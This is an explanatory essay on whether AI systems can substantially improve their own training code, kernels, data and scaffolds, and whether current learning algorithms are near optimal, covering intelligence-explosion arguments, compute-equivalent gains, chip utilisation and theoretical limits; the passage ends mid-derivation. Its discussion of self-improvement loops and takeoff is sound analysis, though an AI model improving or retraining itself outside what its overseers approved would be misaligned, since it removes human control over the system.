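# Can AI systems substantially improve their own code, and are current learning algorithms near optimal?

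## What an AI system's code consists of, and what "near optimal" would mean

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI software, and the improvements make it or its successor better at finding more. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one. It became a practical question once language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write working code. Some researchers expect a generally capable system to find many improvements to its own software and training. Others expect the gains to be small because they think today's models already learn by methods close to the best available.

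People on the two sides often talk past each other, since "its own code" and "close to the best" can each mean several things.

### How developers make a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A neural network computes a probability for every token that might follow, using a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program starts the weights at random values. It then repeatedly runs a new batch of text through the network, measures how badly the network predicted it, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

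The program that does this can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single file of 200 lines of Python that holds a dataset, a network, the training loop and the loop that generates new text. Its opening note, quoted in *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), reads, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." But the dispute is mostly about efficiency. Karpathy's earlier nanochat, which Simon Willison (2025) described on his blog, has about 8,000 lines and can train a model slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in twelve hours on eight rented chips.

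Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, is a larger example whose workings are public. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the second generation stage by stage, starting with data. The first generation learned from 15 trillion tokens of text, and the second added up to 4 trillion more, including images and audio. Before the team accepts a new text source, it runs an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component to measure its contribution. Here, a small trial run uses ordinary web text for 40,000 steps and educational web text for 10,000 more. The candidate source replaces 30% of the educational text, and the new mixture has to perform better than the old one.

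The architecture is the layout of the network, including how many layers it has and how the operations connect. The optimiser is the rule that changes the weights after each batch, and its most important setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each change. In this debate, "learning algorithm" means the architecture, optimiser, training schedule and data recipe together.

Training goes through phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes pretraining on a massive, varied body of text, an optional phase on more specialised data, and post-training on a target dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining text. For Apertus, post-training meant example conversations, practice on problems whose answers a program can check, and training on which of two answers is preferable. Developers then write a scaffold around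 the finished model, which is the code that supplies tools, memory, prompts and a search procedure.

### What "its own code" can refer to

Very little of the result is code in the usual sense. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model fill 132 gigabytes, or about 1.2 terabytes with the optimiser's working records, whereas 8,000 lines of program fit into one megabyte. No one can read the weights as they would read a program. Xu and colleagues, who built the model and published everything about it, do not claim to understand its internal behaviour. They know from their tests how often it fails, but not why.

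A developer can release a model's weights without its training code. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases on what their developers disclosed. None of the 27 open-weight releases met its criterion for access to training code, while all 14 open-source ones did. To rework the whole training procedure, an outsider or an AI system would need a release like the one in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which includes data mixtures, training code and saved weights from every major stage.

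So "improving its own code" can mean changing any of five things:

- The training code. The Apertus team doubled the learning rate of its 70-billion-parameter model after trials favoured the higher value.
- The data recipe. Late in training, a developer swaps some general web text for mathematics and program code.
- The kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. An engineer merges two operations so that the chip fetches the same numbers from memory once instead of twice.
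- The scaffold. A coding assistant gets a rule that it must run the tests before it hands over its work.
- The weights. A company trains a finished model further on its own customer-service conversations.

These differ widely in how soon they improve the system. A new scaffold rule takes effect the same day. A better kernel leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged but produces them with less compute. Changes to the training code or pretraining data take effect only in the next model, after another training run, so the model that improves is usually a successor to the one that made the changes.

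They also differ in how easy they are to check. Small trials had favoured a doubled learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model too, but that result did not carry over to the full run. The full run was also missing training data, and the team discarded it and started again.

### Loss, compute and the size of a gain

The standard measure of prediction error is the loss. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the reported figure is the average over a large text. A model that gives equal probability to each of 27 characters has a loss of ln 27, about 3.3. A model whose uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely characters has a loss of about 2.3. Real text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss on it. The loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss.

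Loss is sometimes a poor proxy for ability. In the discarded Apertus run, the launch scripts silently omitted the high-quality English web text, mathematics and program code. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the scores on tasks did not.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as the network, the data or the computation grows. Researchers measure training computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and large training runs today use 10²⁴ FLOP or more. Because loss falls regularly as compute grows, researchers can measure an improvement in method in units of compute.

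That measurement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new algorithm cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. If a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP now takes 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is 4.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as the gain multiplied by the training compute. If the gain is fourfold, a laboratory that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the improved method gets a result that would have required 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one.

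Much of what this arithmetic counts as algorithmic gain may come from better data, which is why Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress". Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also make the small model seem to need very little compute, because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, but it does not by itself let the leading laboratory build a more capable model with the same compute, so this gain does not translate into effective compute.

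The size of a gain can also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function *f*(*C*), such that training with the new algorithm on compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches training with the old one on compute *C*. A change might have a gain of 2 at 10²¹ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁴. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, at a baseline level of compute but helps a great deal at a higher one. People or AI systems that test changes in small experiments can therefore reject one that would have been very valuable at full size. Measured gains can also grow from year to year without any new inventions, because the runs get bigger.

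### Four senses of "near optimal"

An algorithm might be near optimal in final loss if, with unlimited text and computing time, it would almost reach the irreducible loss. It could still take much longer to train than necessary. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The 2019 method could already reach that loss, but it took hundreds of times longer than later methods.

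An algorithm is near optimal in compute if no other method reaches the same result with substantially fewer FLOP. Compute-equivalent gain measures improvement in this sense, which is usually what people mean when they say that current algorithms have little room for improvement.

Using data optimally is different from using compute optimally, because developers can substitute one for the other. A developer with plenty of text and few chips does best to train on each document about once. If text is scarce and chips are plentiful, it makes sense to train on the same documents repeatedly, or to have a model rewrite them, even though this takes more compute. An algorithm could therefore be near optimal in its use of compute and still miss most of what could be learned from each document.

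Use of the chip is the one sense with a firm number attached. Engineers measure it as model FLOP utilisation. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it:

utilisation = (tokens processed per second × FLOP required per token) ÷ (the chip's peak FLOP per second)

Recent reports put it well below 100%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Apertus ran at 27–30% in the main stages of its smaller model and 20–33% in those of its larger one. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of small Romanian models, the mid-sized models reached about 50%, but the smallest and largest were much lower. Meta's older Llama 3.1 reached 38–43%, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

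Better use of the same chip could yield at most a gain of 100% divided by these figures, which is a factor of 2 at 50% and a little under 5 at 21%. The practical limit is lower. For example, a power cap kept each Apertus chip from ever reaching its nominal peak. There is also some room for improvement outside the kernels, since job start-up, saving and loading weights, and stalls before failures cut the larger model's rate of progress by roughly another 30%. The peak in the formula depends on the number format, so a training method that tolerates shorter, less exact numbers can raise the ceiling. But at a fixed format, better kernels alone cannot produce a hundredfold gain on the same chip.

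The four are independent of one another. For example, a learning algorithm can keep every chip busy or leave them idle most of the time, whether the algorithm itself is wasteful or very good.

### Room, discovery and compounding

To judge whether AI systems can substantially improve AI, we need evidence on three questions. Do methods exist that are substantially better than the current ones in at least one of the four senses? Can AI systems find them with experiments that someone can afford to run? Does finding one make the next easier to find, by enough to outweigh the fact that the easiest ones tend to be found first?

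Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the other two. Even if there is vast room for improvement, a system cannot use it if telling a good idea from a bad one takes a training run it cannot pay for. A system might also be superb at writing kernels but run out of improvements within a month, after a threefold gain.

Compounding is the easiest of the three to take for granted. Suppose a laboratory's researchers improve its methods threefold every year, and an AI system then finds an additional fourfold gain in one afternoon. That gain is worth about fifteen months of ordinary progress, but if nothing else changes, the following year still brings only another factor of three. A graph of effective compute on a logarithmic scale would show a step, with the same slope on either side. The slope would steepen only if the better models sped up the search for new methods by more than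 the search got harder.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that speeds up even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. They point out that this need not happen even when AI can do the research by itself, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may become the bottleneck. In one of their models, total compute use is the sum of the compute used by two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially uses half the compute and AI reduces its half by a factor of 100, the total falls from 1 to 0.505. This is an efficiency gain of just under twofold, and further work on that process cannot push the gain past twofold. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process as well.

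Conversely, a series of gains of a few per cent each would accelerate progress if each one sped up the search for further improvements by more than it raised efficiency, while any remained to be found.

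## Arguments from first principles for large gains and for small ones

People argued about self-improving machines long before any machine could write useful code. They reasoned from general facts about programmers, software and invention, and most of today's arguments come from that period.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. His argument has four steps:

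1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, and intelligence would "explode".

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third holds only if the people who built the first machine had not already found the best design. The fourth also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next designs one 2.5% better, and so on. The total improvement then stays below 22%, however many generations follow.

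*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's argument does not establish the thesis, and most of the later debate is about whether it is true.

### Returns on reinvested ability

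Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much new problem-solving ability a system gets back when it invests its existing ability in improving itself. He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

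In the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same ratio on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor only as a simple example of growth, but it also shows that the length of each round matters as much as the return. A gain of 0.1% per hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies ability about 6,300 times in a year, far more than a single hundredfold gain that takes the whole year. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite software and rent existing computers before it built any chip factories.

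Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount and quality of the design effort that goes into the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. Suppose a system of ability *I* does all its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, *I* grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and progress is linear, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows down. So even if we know that AI does the research, we can predict little about the pace of progress without knowing how recalcitrance changes.

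Yudkowsky worked through a pessimistic case and an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, an amount of work *w* yields only log *w* of improvement. A million units of work yield 19.93 units of improvement (using base-2 logarithms). Adding those units to the next round's work raises the yield by only about 0.00003, so self-improvement stalls almost immediately.

The optimistic case assumes that computers double in speed every 18 months while human researchers work at a constant pace. If the researchers ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the speed would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky concluded only that faster researchers should make faster progress, unless the problems happen to get harder at the same rate. He did not forecast infinite speed, because physical limits would prevent it.

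### Why much might remain to be found

One reason to expect low recalcitrance is that human programming is a weak and recent search process. Natural selection is weaker still. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of a hundred thousand, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Yet selection kept improving the brains of human ancestors, and the later stages did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. If selection got steady returns, a better process should too. People also program with brains that evolved for other purposes, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Yudkowsky saw no reason why improvement should become much harder just above the human level.

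The fossil record is weak evidence for a claim about software. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the most impressive returns come from a single species, and the selection pressure on its ancestors was probably rising. People's weakness at mental arithmetic also doesn't show that their programs are far from optimal. They test those programs on computers and keep what works, and even a weak search can find the best program when there is little room for improvement.

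Chess gives some direct evidence about software gains. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 on hardware that ran 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, not counting its hundreds of custom chess chips. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on hardware that ran 2.4 billion. With a rating gap of that size, the stronger player is expected to win about 95% of the points. This fits the view that people can miss large software gains in a problem they have worked on for decades.

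Another reason is that people can copy software and run it faster. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same cost would run it a thousand times as fast as a person thinks, so it could produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But a training run takes just as long when the system that proposed it thinks faster. Smaller trials are quicker but can give misleading results, as they did for the Apertus team. Faster thinking helps more with kernels, which can take seconds to test.

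The last reason is that nobody has yet looked for many of the improvements. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a neuroscientist's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted this. Convolutional networks, an older type of neural network used mainly for images, date from the 1980s, and slow hardware gave researchers a strong incentive to make them efficient. The author would have expected forty years of work to uncover any huge gains. But the 700-fold fall in the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss came after 2019, when most of those forty years had already passed. Researchers also could not have tested improvements that help only in very large training runs until they could afford such runs. The author called the argument about algorithms the weakest in the post.

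### Hanson and Chollet on where ability comes from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson argued that ability comes from many small innovations and a large stock of knowledge and skills about particular things. On this view, no single insight about intelligence lets one project get far ahead of everyone else, and a clever program without that knowledge and those skills cannot do much.

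Yudkowsky later restated the view as a *k* slightly above 1. He attributed it to Hanson but cautioned that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades with billions of intelligent people in it, and one more intelligent agent contributes only a tiny fraction of its progress. This position still allows for rapid change. Hanson predicted that a world economy with AI would double in size every month to every year, and he expected the gains to be spread across many innovators.

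Small innovations can also compound. A hundred independent gains of 5% multiply to a factor of about 130. If Hanson is right, a self-improving AI would need wide and persistent search more than sudden insight, and a system that can run many searches at once may be capable of that. The point about content is weaker for software than for people, because a copy of a trained model has everything the original learned, whereas each new human researcher needs decades of education.

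A related argument is that humanity's great advantage over chimpanzees was a one-time gain. Once people could talk, and later write, knowledge accumulated across generations, and no further improvement in brains could repeat that step. Yudkowsky accepted that some gains happen only once but thought it unlikely that all the large ones had already happened. For example, people still cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another or rewrite the procedures they think with.

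François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, went further in a 2017 essay, arguing that intelligence depends on its environment, so a better brain in unchanged surroundings gains little. The forum post illustrates the idea with a person of very high IQ who grows up in a rainforest and becomes excellent at identifying plants but does not discover quantum physics.

For research on AI itself, though, much of the relevant environment is a computer. Go is a perfect testing ground for a program that plays Go, because training and use take place in the same simulated world. Similarly, researchers can time a new kernel on the same type of chip that will run it. Chollet's argument is stronger where success depends on something outside the computer, such as whether people find a model useful or whether a drug works.

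### Limits from data, compute and complexity

In a 2017 reply to Bostrom, Sebastian Benthall argued that any intelligent system has to predict well, and that data and compute limit its predictions more than its algorithm does. If so, a system would gain little by rewriting its own code. To improve much further, it would have to gather more data or acquire more hardware, both of which take time in the outside world.

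The forum post makes a similar case from scaling laws, citing DeepMind's 2022 finding that more compute is worthwhile only with more training data. A commenter replied that a scaling law describes one algorithm, so it cannot show how much a different algorithm would learn from the same text. The usual counterexample is people, who learn from far less text than a language model does.

Benthall's claim is hard to dispute as a statement about final loss, because no algorithm can extract information that is absent from its data. It has much less bearing on compute. Even if the available text determined the lowest achievable loss, a new method might reach that loss with a hundredth of the FLOP, and the developer could use the saved compute to run more experiments.

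The post also compares learning with sorting. Bubble sort, an early method for putting a list in order, dates from 1956. The far more efficient quicksort followed in 1959, and later methods such as Timsort (2002) brought only small gains because little improvement was still possible. In the worst case, bubble sort needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million items, and no method that works by comparing items can guarantee fewer than about 18.5 million. The largest possible gain was therefore about 27,000-fold, and programmers achieved most of it within a few years. We know this limit for sorting because mathematicians can prove the minimum number of comparisons. The example shows that an algorithm can be near optimal, but it gives no reason to think that learning algorithms are.

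Another objection comes from complexity theory. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no fast method can find in every case. Many search problems are of this kind, so an AI searching for a better AI might get stuck. Muehlhauser (2012) accepted that P probably does not equal NP but denied that this counts against an intelligence explosion, which requires only that a program improve until it vastly outperforms people. People face the same limits and still make progress on hard problems by using approximations and solving special cases. The mathematics rules out unlimited returns from cleverness alone, but it does not show how far above human level the returns become poor.

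### Programs that ran out of steam

Hall weighed arguments on both sides. In 2007, AI researchers commonly called the idea that a program could improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt had stalled. The best-known attempts were Douglas Lenat's programs AM, which proposed new mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which also revised its own rules of thumb. Both worked well at first and then stopped finding anything interesting.

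A further, theoretical explanation is that every learning system needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it too slow for large problems. Hall also considered the argument that human intelligence might lie below the level at which open-ended improvement begins, just as chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI.

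Hall objected that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. He was persuaded by the example of science, where individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions but the community tries many biases and keeps those that fit the world. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, and he saw no upper bound on what that community could learn.

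He therefore thought unlimited self-improvement would be possible only once there were many AIs at the level of research scientists, so the takeoff would be slower than others feared. As part of his reasoning, he predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming is among the first jobs that language models have changed. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models on his site Interconnects, described engineering as already becoming automated.

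The argument from the scientific community is also incomplete when the members are copies of one model. A community overcomes its members' biases because the members differ, but copies share the same training and therefore many of the same biases.

### Whether a network can improve what it cannot read

Deep learning looks unpromising under an older account of self-improvement. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. It could read its own code, find a clumsy method for storing memories and write a better one.

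A language model cannot do this with its weights, because they do not come in separate parts with known functions. To find out which weights to change and by how much, the model would have to run examples and measure its errors, which the training program already does. Thinking hard about the weights therefore seems unlikely to beat ordinary training.

The reply is that the weights are like a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer produces from readable source code. A programmer who wants a better program edits the source and compiles it again. For a language model, the source is the training code and the data recipe. People already improve both without understanding the weights, so not understanding them does not prevent self-improvement of this kind. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* describes the same two routes, better training algorithms and better training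 data, and says that current models get most of their behaviour from the data.

But compiling takes minutes, while a full training run can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. A developer also has to test the result, whereas a Gödel machine, a theoretical program, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change helps. The remaining objection is therefore about cost and delay. It doesn't apply to better kernels or scaffolds, which need no retraining.

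### Lambert's frictions

Lambert accepts that AI systems now help to build their successors but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He writes that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, larger improvements in each round than in the last, and no loss of efficiency as the process runs. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and he calls what remains "lossy self-improvement".

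Some of the friction comes from the kind of research that AI can automate. Agents are good at lowering one number, such as the loss on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and judge a model by many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls AutoML, a field that was supposed to automate the choice of architectures and settings when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he worked. AutoML searched mostly among options that people had defined, though, while language models can read the literature and write new options themselves. Lambert expects them to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon. Improving a single number can also be useful if it is the right one. For example, faster kernels let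 the same chips run more experiments.

Then there is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a computation speeds up when *n* processors share part of it. If *p* is the share they can divide among them:

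speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If agents can do 90% of the work in parallel, ten of them speed it up 5.3 times and ten thousand speed it up just under 10 times, because the remaining 10% still has to be done in sequence. One reader of Interconnects asked whether that sequential share is fixed or only today's bottleneck. If AI systems also learned to choose the tasks and judge the results, the parallel share might rise to 99% and the maximum speed-up to 100 times. But the agents would still compete for chips to run their experiments.

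The remaining friction is political. Executives decide who gets computing time, and Lambert doubts that they would give an AI billions of dollars' worth to run experiments from start to finish. He does not consider this a large obstacle. A laboratory that feared losing to a rival might give an AI that much computing time.

These points reflect an older idea, the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert quotes a passage that supports this with evidence that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Yudkowsky gives examples on both sides. Scientific papers have multiplied without an obvious increase in the pace of change, but Intel's chips improved faster than its research spending grew. He concluded that no single law of returns covers every field, and that arguing from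 a favourite historical example proves little.

Lambert thinks AI could keep improving until it can replace most remote workers, even without a runaway loop of self-improvement.

### What evidence would test the premises

Good's first two steps need no experiment. The disagreement rests on the following claims, which are empirical:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
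| Researchers have missed large improvements | New searches find large gains in training code that experts have already tuned | Long, well-funded searches of such code find only a few per cent |
| Cheap tests identify good changes | Gains in small runs hold in full-size runs | Gains often vanish or reverse at full size |
| Algorithms matter, as well as data and chips | A new method needs far less compute than an old one on the same data | Most of the advantage disappears when both methods use the same data |
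| Small innovations add up | The combined gain is close to the product of the separate gains | The innovations overlap, and the combined gain is much smaller |
| More agents bring more progress | Discoveries keep rising as agents multiply on a fixed number of chips | Extra agents repeat one another or wait for chips |
| Each gain makes the next easier | Progress speeds up while human labour and chips stay fixed | The effort per gain rises faster than the ability of the systems doing the work |

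## What theory says about the best possible learning algorithm

Several theorems concern the best possible learner or the fastest possible program, but none gives the minimum compute needed to learn to predict text. A proven minimum, like the one for sorting, would settle much of the dispute about learning algorithms. Scaling laws and chip specifications give more useful numbers, although a scaling law is only a fit to past experiments.

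### No learner is best at everything

The "no free lunch" theorems from the 1990s show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average across every possible problem of a given kind. Suppose a learner sees some items labelled 0 or 1 and has to predict the label of a new item. Exactly half of the labellings that agree with what it has seen give the new item a 0. So if every labelling is equally likely, any learner will be right half the time, including one that guesses at random.

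Almost all the problems that these theorems average over have no pattern, so the theorems don't rule out a general-purpose learning algorithm for data that does have patterns. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite them to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm can exist. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Ordinary text and program code compress far more than that, so they belong to a tiny minority of possible data.

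Some learners do better than others on average if simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are already biased towards that structure. The no free lunch theorems therefore allow a learner that is much better at text, code and images. They do rule out one that is better at everything, including random noise, but nobody needs a learner to be good at noise.

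### An ideal predictor that nobody can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor for data with any computable pattern. Its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could assign probabilities to the data. A program of *K* bits starts with a weight of 2^−*K*, and after each new symbol, the programs that predicted it well gain weight.

To see why this works, suppose one program of *K* bits gives the true probabilities. Because the average includes that program, the predictor gives any text at least 2^−*K* times the probability that the true program gives it. In logarithms, the predictor's total loss on a text exceeds the true program's by at most *K* bits, however long the text is.

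If a one-gigabyte program could compute the true probabilities of human text, the predictor's average excess loss over 1.4 trillion tokens would be at most 0.004 per token, far better than any language model that has learned from the same amount of text. If the program had to be 100 gigabytes, the bound would be 0.4, worse than what DeepMind achieved in 2022. Nobody knows how long the shortest such program is. It might be very long, because predicting text well requires many facts about the world.

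Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to run every program, including those that never finish, and no general method can identify them in advance. More computing time brings an approximation closer to the ideal, but we can never tell how close it is. Solomonoff's result suggests that an algorithm could learn much more from each document, but it does not show how much compute that would take.

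### Searching for the fastest program

Other results concern speed. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reviews Levin search, which applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. Levin search runs all programs at once, gives a program of *l* bits a 2^−*l* share of the time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. If the fastest program has *l* bits and takes *t* steps, including the check, Levin search takes at most 2^*l* × *t* steps.

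Theorists call this optimal up to a constant, because 2^*l* does not grow with the size of the problem. But the constant is about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program. Karpathy's 200-line microgpt would be about 64,000 bits long at 40 characters a line, and its constant would have more than 19,000 digits.

Hutter found a way to replace this factor with a factor of 5. Given a program that solves a problem, his algorithm does three jobs in parallel:

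- It spends 10% of its time listing proofs, in search of programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit.
- It spends another 10% working out those time limits for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

On large enough inputs, Hutter's method takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose speed can be proved and whose time limit is quick to compute. But it also needs a fixed number of extra steps, which doubles with each extra bit in the length of the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, Hutter's bound on that number is more than 10³⁰⁰. *The New AI*, which discusses both methods, acknowledges that such constants may make them infeasible in practice. Hutter adds that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, which surely include training a useful assistant.

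Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied the idea to a program that rewrites itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary method for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. When it finds a proof that a rewrite will serve the goal better than leaving the code alone, it makes the change. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the proof also has to show that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

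A Gödel machine has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Some true statements cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, and others have proofs that would take too long to find. This rules out almost every improvement of interest in machine learning. Developers choose an optimiser because it did well in trial runs, and nobody can write down axioms that would let them derive the loss it reaches on web text. More recent systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use tests instead of proofs, so they cannot guarantee that a change is an improvement.

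### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is faster by as large a margin as we like on all but finitely many inputs. For example, the second program might need only the square root of the number of steps the first takes. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end.

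Blum's speedup theorem shows that some problems have no optimal algorithm, so we can't assume that there is one for current learning methods to be close to. But the theorem doesn't imply that AI systems can improve themselves without limit. Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and there is no particular reason to think that learning from text is one of them. Hutter points out that the sequence of faster programs is incomputable, so no procedure can produce them one after another. Each program in the sequence is faster than the last on all but finitely many inputs, and those exceptions could include every input that anyone will ever use. A real computer can also hold only a finite number of programs, so for any fixed test on that computer, one of them is the best.

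### How close a large model comes to the loss floor

For an estimate of how much loss remains, we have to turn to experiments. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

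*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which they interpret as the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training. The other letters are fitted constants. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

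Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got different constants. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the constants differed because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit gave about 20, in line with the team's two other methods.

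With Chinchilla's values of *N* and *D*, the two fits give:

| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| *A*/*N*^α | 406.4/*N*^0.3392 = 0.085 | 482.0/*N*^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| *B*/*D*^β | 410.7/*D*^0.2849 = 0.142 | 2085.4/*D*^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Total loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |

On either fit, most of the loss is irreducible. Only 12% of the total is reducible on the original fit and 8% on the re-fit. (With the rounded exponents in the body of the DeepMind paper, 0.34 and 0.28, the reducible loss comes out at 0.247.)

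These figures are uncertain. The two estimates of *E* differ by 0.124, more than half of the reducible loss on the original fit. Chinchilla was also larger than any model used to fit the formula, so the calculation is an extrapolation. *E* is the limit that this family of models seems to approach, so a different kind of model might achieve a lower loss.

### Little room in loss, much room in compute

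Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a very large difference in compute. A loss 9–13% above the floor therefore does not imply that a model's learning algorithm is about 90% efficient.

Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer who splits it in the best way increases *N* in proportion to *C*^(β/(α+β)), where *C* is the compute. Substituting this into the formula makes both reducible terms fall at the same rate:

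reducible loss ∝ *C*^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

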